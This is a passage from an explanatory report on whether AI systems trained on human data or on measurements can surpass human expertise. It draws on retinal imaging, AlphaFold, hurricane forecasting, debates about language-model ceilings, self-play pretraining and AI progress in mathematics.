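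Two years later Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues published *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*. They trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients, but took the answers from the patients' records: age, sex, blood pressure, whether they smoked, and whether they later had a heart attack or stroke. The network told men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age to within 3.3 years on average. It was much worse at identifying smokers (0.71) and people who would have a serious heart problem within five years (0.70), presumably because a photograph of the eye holds less information about these.

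Eye doctors had no method for telling a patient's sex from such a picture. In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance and no better than 31 non-experts. This task therefore has almost no range of human skill for an AI system to pass through.

Delavari's team studied what their own network responded to, listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes, and tested them on new photographs. The tests confirmed five, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men. After the team taught them these features, the ophthalmologists' scores rose significantly from chance level. As with the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas, the range of human performance rose after a machine had passed it.

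A third study falls between the two designs. Some diabetic patients develop swelling at the centre of the retina, which is hard to see in a flat photograph but can be measured directly with a three-dimensional scan. In 2020 Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network to detect the swelling in photographs, with answers taken from the scans. The network caught 85 per cent of the cases and correctly cleared 80 per cent of the eyes without swelling. Retinal specialists looking at the same photographs caught 82 to 85 per cent but cleared only 45 to 50 per cent, so they would send more patients for needless scans.

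The specialists did well above chance, since flagging 85 per cent of eyes at random would clear only 15 per cent of the healthy ones. So there was a range of human performance to cross, and the network finished clearly beyond it. If it had been trained on the specialists' own readings of the photographs, it could not have learned which of their false alarms were false.

Regulators also came to prefer measurements. In April 2018 the United States Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system to give a screening result for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the picture. In its trial of 900 patients, it detected 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the rest. A specialist reading centre determined the reference answers from wider photographs and three-dimensional scans that the system did not see.

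### Why progress often slows near human level when people supply the answers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, teaches that a system's accuracy often rises quickly until it nears human level and more slowly after that.

On tasks such as recognising objects or speech, people are already close to the best possible score. Some photographs are too blurred and some recordings too noisy for anyone to get right, so a system that matches people has little error left to remove. Two ways of improving a system also become much less useful once it does better than people. Until then, developers can pay people to label more examples, and these labels are on average better than the system's own answers. Developers can also look through the system's mistakes and ask why a person would have got them right.

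They also lose a reference point. Suppose a team of doctors discussing each case makes errors on 0.5 per cent of pictures, while a system makes errors on 0.6 per cent of its training pictures and 0.8 per cent of new ones. Its training error can fall by at least 0.1 percentage points, but its error rises by 0.2 points on new pictures, so that gap deserves attention first. If the training error were 0.3 per cent and the error on new pictures 0.4, nobody could say whether the lowest possible error was 0.2 per cent or 0.05, and therefore which problem was larger.

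Most of Ng's examples of systems that far outperform people predict which advertisement someone will click, how long a delivery will take or who will repay a loan. These systems learn from records of what happened, and companies have many millions of them.

Errors in the reference answers add a limit of their own. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, a grader is right with probability *a*, and the reference answer is wrong with probability *e*. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

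measured score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The first part covers the cases where both are right, and the second the cases where both are wrong and therefore agree. If a doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time writes the reference answers, a system that is never wrong scores only 90 per cent. A majority vote among several such doctors is wrong less often, so the same system would score higher.

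| Source of the reference answers | Reference wrong | Another doctor scores | A system that is right 97% of the time scores | A perfect system scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 10% | 82.0% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 87.8% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Majority of seven | 0.3% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 99.7% |

In the first row, the score of a system that improved steadily to perfection would pass the doctors' 82 per cent and then stop at 90. Someone who saw only the scores might attribute this plateau, a little above human level, to the system rather than to errors made by the doctor who wrote the answers.

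Mistakes that doctors share do more damage. Suppose the reference is wrong for 10 in every 100 pictures, and 6 of those 10 errors come from a habit that all the doctors have, such as reading a harmless speck as a bleed. A system that learns the habit from the labels can score up to 96 per cent, while a system that is always right scores 90. Further training on these labels rewards the system for repeating the doctors' mistake.

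Better labels can therefore restart progress. In 2018 Krause and colleagues had three retinal specialists discuss disputed photographs until they agreed. A majority vote of three ophthalmologists had missed about 16 per cent of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the specialists identified. The team then used sharper photographs and tuned their network on a small number of the agreed verdicts, and its AUC rose from 0.934 to 0.986. Some of that gain came from the sharper photographs, and the share due to better labels is unknown.

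Ng met the same difficulty at Landing AI, his company that builds systems to inspect manufactured goods. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, he writes that experts could not agree on whether a mark was a scratch, and that people transcribing speech differed over "um" and "erm". He points out that a researcher can publish a paper about beating humans if a model scores 91 per cent against such inconsistent labels and a person scores 90. A hospital would learn little from that, because it also cares about safety, bias and rare diseases.

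Ng's account fits the first retinal study well. The network learned from doctors' votes, performed slightly better than the typical doctor, and stopped improving with more of the same labels. Ng's account does not apply to Poplin's network, because the correct answers it learned from did not depend on doctors' judgment.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Laboratories measure the shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or by photographing frozen copies of it with an electron microscope, which can take months or years. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

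The second version, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues described in 2021 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured and placed in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It also used large databases of protein sequences from many species. When two units touch in a folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so units that vary together across species are probably close to each other. Late in development, the team used the network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 more proteins and trained it on the most confident predictions as well, for a modest gain. None of this training used biologists' guesses as targets.

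The test was a contest called CASP, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. The main score, GDT, lays the prediction over the measured shape and counts how many units fall close to their measured position:

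GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of units within 1 ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, and the others are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8. If 60 per cent of a protein's units are within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 95 within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 83.75. By the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi's rough guide, a random prediction gets about 20, one with the overall layout right gets about 50, and a score above 90 requires the small details to be right too.

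John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regards a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. The threshold is below 100 because measurements of the same protein also differ from each other. Proteins flex, and packing them into a crystal bends them slightly. Terwilliger and colleagues found in 2023 that two crystal structures of the same protein, in crystals packed differently, typically differed by about 0.6 ångströms, while AlphaFold's predictions differed from crystal structures by about 1.0. A perfect score against one laboratory's structure would mean reproducing that laboratory's errors, just as doctors' mistakes limit a retinal network. But the error here is a fraction of an atom's width, and a better instrument can reduce it.

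Human level is hard to define for this task. Nobody can read a sequence of 300 amino acids and write down where each one ends up in the folded protein. Unaided people have solved pieces of the problem, as Linus Pauling did when he deduced the spiral that appears in most proteins, but they have almost no ability to predict the structure of a whole protein.

People with computers did better. CASP let expert teams spend about three weeks on a protein with any software they liked, while fully automatic programs had three days. In Foldit, an online game released in 2008, players pull a protein into shape on the screen while the program scores how stable it is. On most of ten test proteins, its players matched or beat Rosetta, a leading program of the time. In 2011 they produced a model of a viral protein that let scientists solve its structure after more than ten years of failed attempts.

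These computer-assisted people provide the only meaningful human range. In the decade to 2016, the best teams scored around 40 or lower on the hardest proteins in the contest. The first AlphaFold scored just under 60 on such proteins in 2018. The second scored 87 in 2020, and its median over all the proteins was 92.4. The second AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best team.

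So the second step, of nearly 30 points, was larger than the first, and it began from a level above what expert teams had managed. Progress did not slow near the expert level. Since then, the accuracy of the measurements has limited progress on single proteins, and researchers have stopped comparing the programs with people. DeepMind released the program's code in 2021, and nearly all the strong teams in the next contest built on it.

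### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasts can be checked against what happens a few days later. The United States National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in its area, giving the position and wind speed up to five days ahead, and scores them all after the season. These forecasts go back decades and each has a named author, so they offer a good standard of human performance. Like the expert teams in CASP, though, the forecasters have computer assistance. They work from a dozen or more models and their own judgement of which to trust.

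Most of the older models solve the equations of air movement and heat, whereas Google DeepMind's model learned from past weather. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric records and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told Michigan Public that such models find patterns in these records too subtle for a person to extract. The data are not purely measurements, however, because physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained, as Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, notes in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

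Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how the center scores a forecast. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the position in the "best track", a history of the storm that analysts write afterwards. To allow for easy and hard seasons, they compare it with the error of a simple baseline, a model that knows only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved:

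skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline's average error three days ahead was 293.5 nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The official forecasts had an average error of 81.4 nautical miles, a skill of 72 per cent, and DeepMind's model had an average error of 66.5, a skill of 77 per cent.

Human analysts produce the best track and smooth out the storm's small wobbles, so it can be 5 to 10 miles from the storm's actual position. That gap matters for a 12-hour forecast, where the average error is about 20 nautical miles, but hardly matters for a three-day forecast.

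| Average track error in 2025, nautical miles | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic, DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |

This was the model's first season in use, and it missed the earliest storms. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific. The model and the official forecasts predicted wind speed about equally well in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were better at every range. Three days ahead, their average error was 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for the model.

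DeepMind's model has a smaller lead over the official human forecasts than over earlier models. The company tested it on the storms of 2023 and 2024 and found its three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which it equates with about a decade of progress. In the Atlantic, the model's three-day error is 18 per cent lower than that of the official forecasts. The center cut its own errors at one to three days by about 75 per cent over roughly two decades, or close to 7 per cent a year, and at that pace the model's lead amounts to about three years of progress. Forecasters had already gained a good deal by combining models.

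The lead grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures that Franklin compiled up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30 per cent at five days. On wind speed the model matched the forecasters, and the best results came from HCCA, the center's blend of models, which corrects each one for its recent errors.

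Figures for the whole season do not exist yet. The center published its 2025 report on 30 March 2026, so the next is likely in spring 2027. It will cover few Atlantic storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there, only one of which, Isaias, became a hurricane. Most of the report's evidence will come from the Pacific, where activity was above average.

Isaias also shows why the official forecast is becoming a poor measure of what people can do alone. Early on, the conventional models sent the storm towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's AI model had it hitting the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore in October (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the center's forecasters closely matched their predictions to DeepMind's from the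 first advisory, and called for a Category 2 storm before it had a name. The center also added the model to some of its blends in 2026.

A system that learns from measurements can be at expert level on one part of a task and worse than a beginner's rule of thumb on another, even with the same kind of training data for both. In 2025 the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did about as well as DeepMind's on storm tracks. On wind speed, Lowry writes, it was worse than a simple average of past storms because it greatly underestimated how strong storms would get. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season.

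### What forecasters still add

Part of the gap in track error arises because the center deliberately changes its forecast gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, as Lowry explains. Models can swing back and forth with each new run, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a city need a stable forecast. During Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast but at first jumped around far more. Its record on consistency is mixed, since the center's director, Michael Brennan, told KSL that the AI models had been more consistent than the physics-based ones for Isaias.

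Forecasters also choose between models that disagree, and they use information that the models do not. Brown's example is live data from aircraft and satellites, which a specialist uses to work out a storm's current structure.

Sudden strengthening may be the most important case. The center defines it as a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's top winds within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts caught more of these episodes in the 2023 to 2025 seasons than the models they were compared with. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model was in use. In 2025, when Hurricane Melissa's winds were still at 80 miles an hour, the model led forecasters to predict correctly that the storm would reach Category 5.

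Its forecasts are more cautious on average. 中村 (2026), in *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか*, describes a University at Albany study of storms around the world between June 2022 and May 2026. The model's average error in wind speed one to five days ahead was lower than that of the American government's hurricane model. But it tended to forecast storms as too weak, more so at longer ranges, and it underestimated sudden strengthening. It was also overconfident, with actual wind speeds falling outside its stated range too often. The researchers tested an older version, so the newer one may do better. Brian Tang, who led the study, thinks a forecaster who knows about the bias can watch for it and check the model against other forecasts and observations.

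## Language models trained on human text

A language model learns from text that contains people's opinions, guesses and mistakes alongside recorded facts such as trial results, prices and weather reports. In pretraining it only has to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it gets no separate score for truth. Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns this way can exceed the knowledge of the people who wrote the text.

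### Silver's argument for a ceiling

In 2026 David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, compared human data to fossil fuel and said that a model trained on the writing of a flat-earth society would keep describing the earth as flat. He and Richard Sutton had made a similar argument in 2025. They wrote that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. They argue that people got past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world.

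A language model trained on the writing of a society that believes the Earth is flat could still learn that it is round, depending on what else the society wrote down. If sailors recorded which stars they saw at each port, and astronomers noted the round shadow on the Moon during lunar eclipses, the model could predict those records better by working out the Earth's shape. It would be in the same position as a model learning from Tycho Brahe's planet tables. If the society wrote only doctrine, the model would have no evidence to correct it. Even a model that had worked out the truth would probably answer "flat" to a direct question, because that is what the society's writers would have written.

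Training after pretraining doesn't necessarily remove the limit. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Human raters scoring a language model's answers might likewise mark down a good idea because it looks wrong to them. Kahn writes that purists such as Silver therefore want AI to discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. But the version of AlphaGo that played move 37 had first learned from human games. The example is therefore a reason to doubt human judges, but gives little reason to avoid starting from human data.

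### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related limit, the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, formulated the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on what people have thought and written may be confined to the concepts people already have. He argues that computation alone cannot discover a new basic concept, because something that experiences the world has to connect symbols with reality. If he is right, a model might beat people only through speed and memory.

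Their thought experiment trains a modern model on as much text as models get today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. On this view, the fast gains on today's tests show that models have mastered knowledge people have already defined and can check, and AI's progress in reasoning would slow around human level.

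The experiment asks for a very long step, though. Nobody alive before Newton could have reached general relativity either, and the measurements that led physicists to quantum mechanics did not exist. A failure might show only that the evidence was missing. A fairer test would ask for the next step, such as Newton's law of gravity. Kepler had published in 1619 that the square of a planet's period, *T*², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, *r*³. An object moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at a rate that depends on the same two quantities:

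acceleration = 4π²*r* / *T*², which is proportional to *r* / *r*³ = 1 / *r*²

The inverse-square law follows from Kepler's in one line, but writing that line requires the idea that a planet is always accelerating towards the Sun. The barrier is supposed to rule out new concepts of this kind.

AlphaZero offers some evidence against a general barrier, since researchers found ideas in it that were absent from human games. But the rules of chess had supplied the board and the pieces, and Lerchner's argument is about a world where nobody has supplied the equivalent.

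Genewein and colleagues think that a large group of models might become superhuman even if each model stopped near human level. They estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer who can run 10,000 copies of a model today could run 10 million in three years, and the copies could divide up a problem as a company or research institute does. Whether the group overcomes the limits of its individual members depends on whether the copies have different ideas, which the report gives some reason to doubt. Human groups gain from diversity as well as numbers, today's AI agents often specialise only because someone gave them different instructions, and how much a group of identical models gains is an open question. A vote among copies cannot remove a mistake they all make. A large group could therefore outwork any human organisation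 on tasks that divide into parts and still lack a concept that none of its members can form.

New concepts also have to be checked against reality, which takes time. If the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues expect this to limit AI to the pace of experiments. Silver's alternative, learning from experience, faces the same difficulty. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel with Silver and two particle physicists. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that a system could in principle learn by trial and error to run the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but a single mistake would melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, as in Go, whereas physical experiments take time and money. Silver agreed that it isn't always the right method and recommended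 it where a system can learn from small mistakes.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human text need not limit a model to human abilities, because the model's task is to predict the text, which can take more intelligence than producing it. People who expect such a limit often reason that a model trained to copy human text has no use for abilities that humans lack.

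One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves. A writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that has read only "8,633" must find the factors to predict what comes next. If the primes are very large, the writer can still multiply them easily, but factoring the product is practically impossible for the model.

Less artificial text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper records findings that its authors may not have been able to guess. A news story reports events that nobody foresaw. An author may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computing for each token. Yudkowsky also points out that a model has to predict people's errors, which is different from being prone to them.

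The training score shows how this works. For each token, the model's loss is

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Suppose half the writers on a subject always give the right answer and the other half always give the same wrong one. A model that cannot tell them apart does best by giving each answer a probability of 50 per cent, which gives a loss of 1 bit. If it can tell from earlier sentences which kind of writer it is reading, its loss falls almost to zero. This requires knowing the right answer, the usual wrong answer and the signs of an expert. Training therefore rewards the model for knowing what the best writers know, and continues to reward improvements beyond that point.

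A language model's writing may not show how well it predicts text. When a text looks like a novice's, a perfect predictor continues it with the mistakes a novice would make. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who plays a character's errors without sharing them. A model could therefore be far above human level at prediction and still write at the level of the person whose text it is continuing, until a prompt or further training brings out its full ability.

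In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky called it a mathematical truth that a language model's task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter objected that the comparison makes no sense, because human brains also predict, using data from the senses, and their task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to rebut the claim that training on human text can't take a model beyond that text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise argues that people are predictors at the same level of description as AI systems.

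The other objection is stronger. Even if the training objective rewards superhuman ability, a network of practical size trained on the available text may not acquire it. One commenter saw no reason to think that current designs could become such good predictors. Yudkowsky's argument removes the reason to expect a ceiling exactly at human level, but it doesn't establish how far real models will get.

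Text-guessing experiments allow a rough comparison between people and models. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English passages one letter at a time. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated that a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one. He could give only a range because the guesses didn't reveal the exact probabilities people assigned to each letter. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, averaged about 0.7 bits per character on a large mixed collection of English text. This is near the better end of Shannon's range, though the comparison is only rough because the passages were different. GPT-3 was far from human level at most other things, so a model can apparently match people at predicting text well before it matches them at tasks that use those predictions.

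### Models that know nothing after a given year

One could test the flat-earth and pre-Newtonian arguments by training a model only on text from before some date and asking it for something people discovered later. Several teams have built models with such cutoffs, and their work shows why this test is hard to do well.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. The model was free of later ideas, but its writing was less fluent and cogent than real writing of the period. It would be a poor test of whether a model can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed a year after its cutoff. GPT-1914 is about the size of GPT-2 (2019), and a model that size can't do much physics even when trained on modern text. If it failed, the cause might be its size. A fair test needs a second model,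 trained the same way on modern text, that can explain the theory.

Collections of old text may also contain later writing. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether later text has affected models trained up to a cutoff date. One check measures how well a model predicts a short description of each event, and its predictions get worse from around the cutoff onwards. Another tests the model with questions about the events, and counts a correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a sign that later text has leaked into the training data. This makes sense for checking a cutoff, but a model could also answer correctly by working out the answer, so anyone testing for discovery would have to rule out leaks by other means.

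A model's cutoff is also imprecise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a nominal cutoff of 1840. The test compares how well it and a modern model predict year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after that date. The 1840 model's relative performance worsens gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles that dominate its later training material stop at 1820, because officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. Models without the same cutoff also showed a decline, so the measure can't isolate the effect of the cutoff date.

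Recent scientific text is more plentiful and easier to date. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text from no later than its year. Comparing successive models could show when a finding becomes predictable from earlier work. But the models are built to fill in hidden words in passages of up to 512 tokens, which is far short of proposing a theory.

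These results leave the pre-Newtonian question open. The thought experiment also assumes more early scientific text than people ever wrote, so any real version will use either a much smaller model or a much later cutoff date.

### Forecasts that progress would level off

Between 2023 and 2025, there were several forecasts that language models would soon stop improving. One argument, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, was that their errors build up. As a commenter under Yudkowsky's post explained in 2023, a model learns from human text but reads its own output as it writes. After a mistake, such as falsely stating that a queen has been captured in chess, it treats the mistake as true and drifts further from the text it was trained on.

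If each token has a small independent chance *e* of starting such a drift, the chance of producing *n* tokens without one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a model gets through 1,000 tokens 37 per cent of the time and 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts, so long tasks would be almost impossible. Other commenters replied that people also make mistakes and correct them, and that a model could do the same if something outside it showed where it had gone wrong.

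The replies have held up better. Genewein and colleagues list, among the achievements of 2026, an AI run that rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks. A system whose errors only accumulated could not have done this. But software errors are easy to detect, because running the code can reveal them, so this success is weaker evidence about long tasks that offer no such signal.

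Other forecasts concerned the supply of text. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining in its existing form would end because computing power was growing but there was only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, a comparison Silver later made too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that usable human text will run out within the decade, and agree that models are growing faster than the supply of new text.

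Developers responded by changing the training. In the latest models, the stages after pretraining, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining or more. The models also improve their answers by working through problems at length before replying. The forecast that AI progress would level off has failed, but the narrower forecast about models trained only to predict human text has hardly been tested, because developers stopped relying on such training alone. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post made this point in 2024, calling the capabilities of such a model an "academic" question.

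In January 2026, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reported that a growing number of researchers still doubted that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could lead to superintelligence. They included Silver, Sutskever and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. Some doubted that transformers could go much beyond their abilities at the time. The article also noted that many researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed. By October, AI systems had settled open problems in mathematics, so the doubt that transformers could improve much lasted less than a year. Whether they can lead to superintelligence is still an open question.

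### Pretraining with no human data

If human text is a limited source of training data, it matters whether a model can make its own. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried the extreme case in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, where two networks start from random settings and never train on anything people wrote.

One network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. Each program outputs a string of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the bytes before it, as a language model predicts tokens. The generator trains by reinforcement learning to write programs that help the learner improve.

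The difficult part is choosing the generator's reward. The team first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can make its output as hard to predict as it likes by adding random bytes, from which the learner gains nothing. They settled on a reward that compares the direction in which new output would move the learner's parameters with the direction in which those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. Output that the learner has already mastered hardly moves the parameters, and random output moves them in unrelated directions, so both get little reward. The generator gets the most reward for programs slightly beyond what the learner can do, in a direction in which it is already making progress.

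Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on, including English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its loss fell steadily as they spent more computing, following the curve

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the amount of computing, *E* is a floor that more computing can't lower, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to each kind of data. If *α* were 0.2, for example, halving the part above the floor would take 32 times as much computing. The fitted values of *α* were similar to those from training directly on real data. This means that the loss fell at a similar rate, not that it reached a similar level.

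The improvement depended on the generator's learning. When the team drew programs at random from the same language, the loss fell much more slowly. Self-play found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within about 500 rounds, while 164 million random programs included none of these. Training on artificial sentences from hand-designed grammars worked better for text and computer code, but worse for images, music and speech.

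The learner could also pick up a new task from examples, without further training. With enough examples, it reversed strings of symbols and looked up stored items with almost 100 per cent accuracy. When adding numbers, it first guessed the most common bytes, then switched to copying earlier ones. After about four examples it got the lower half of each answer right, and after about eight it got the upper half right too.

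These findings bear on the abstraction barrier because the learner acquired useful patterns without any human concepts in its data. People did design the programming language and choose the reward, after trying several alternatives on a small scale. They also used the learner's loss on web text and DNA to pick settings such as the learning rate, but never trained it on that data.

The models are small, with fewer than 25 million parameters each, half as many as the chess networks that learned from weak players' games, and a context of only 4,096 bytes. Nobody knows yet whether the trend continues at larger sizes. The tests also didn't compare the learner with people, so they don't show where it falls in the range of human performance.

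More computing also can't teach such a model facts about a particular world. Cowsik and colleagues separate universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from what they call contingent information, which includes the words of a language and the events of history. Self-play can produce only universal structure, so the model would never learn that English speakers call a dog a dog, or what shape the Earth is. This lack of contingent information raises the floor *E*.

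In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, co-founders of Oak Lab, call artificial data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that a system has to keep learning from the world. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that their method could start from an already trained model, to see whether self-generated data still brings gains once useful human text becomes scarce. They don't offer it as a replacement for real data.

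## Mathematics, from human text to checked proofs

The AI systems that have gone furthest in mathematics were trained first on human text and then on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Mathematics has tests at every level, from school exercises to previously unsolved problems, so researchers can track AI progress across the whole range of human ability in a single subject.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

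In March 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best language model they tested solved about 7 per cent. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each.

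| Date | Test or problem | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | MATH | 7% | 40% for the student, 90% for the medallist |
| June 2022 | MATH | 50% (Google's Minerva) | As above |
| July 2024 | Olympiad | 28 of 42 points (Google DeepMind) | Silver medal; gold began at 29 |
| September 2024 | 500 MATH problems | 95% (OpenAI's o1) | As above |
| July 2025 | Olympiad | 35 points (Google DeepMind and OpenAI) | Gold medal |
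| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | Disproved | Open since 1946 |
| July 2026 | Olympiad | 42 points (Huawei and Xiaohongshu) | 7 of 666 contestants did as well |
| October 2026 | Unique Games Conjecture | Proved | Open since 2002 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Proved by a mathematician working with an AI model | Open since 1859 |

The Olympiad scores understate the progress between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the system spent up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours in all. In 2025 the models were given the problems in English and finished within the contestants' time limit.

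By then AI was starting on unsolved problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives 706. They included the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can even slightly beat a standard approximation method, unless every problem in a very large class has a fast solution. Later that month OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. They also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

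On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day the Lean community had run several independent checking programs on it and certified both the statement and the proof.

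AI had reached the doctoral student's level by June 2022 and settled a famous open problem about four years later. The time from the first MATH scores to the Riemann hypothesis was between five and six years. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion.

Progress did not slow visibly at expert level. Olympiad scores rose by seven points a year until the test ran out of points. The unit distance conjecture fell ten months after the first gold-medal scores, and the Riemann hypothesis fell six months after that. Many people expected the top of the range to hold longer. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent. (The Millennium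 problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.)

The open problems are a biased sample, because companies mostly announce their successes. When OpenAI published ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems and failed (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had been calling it the hard case for decades.

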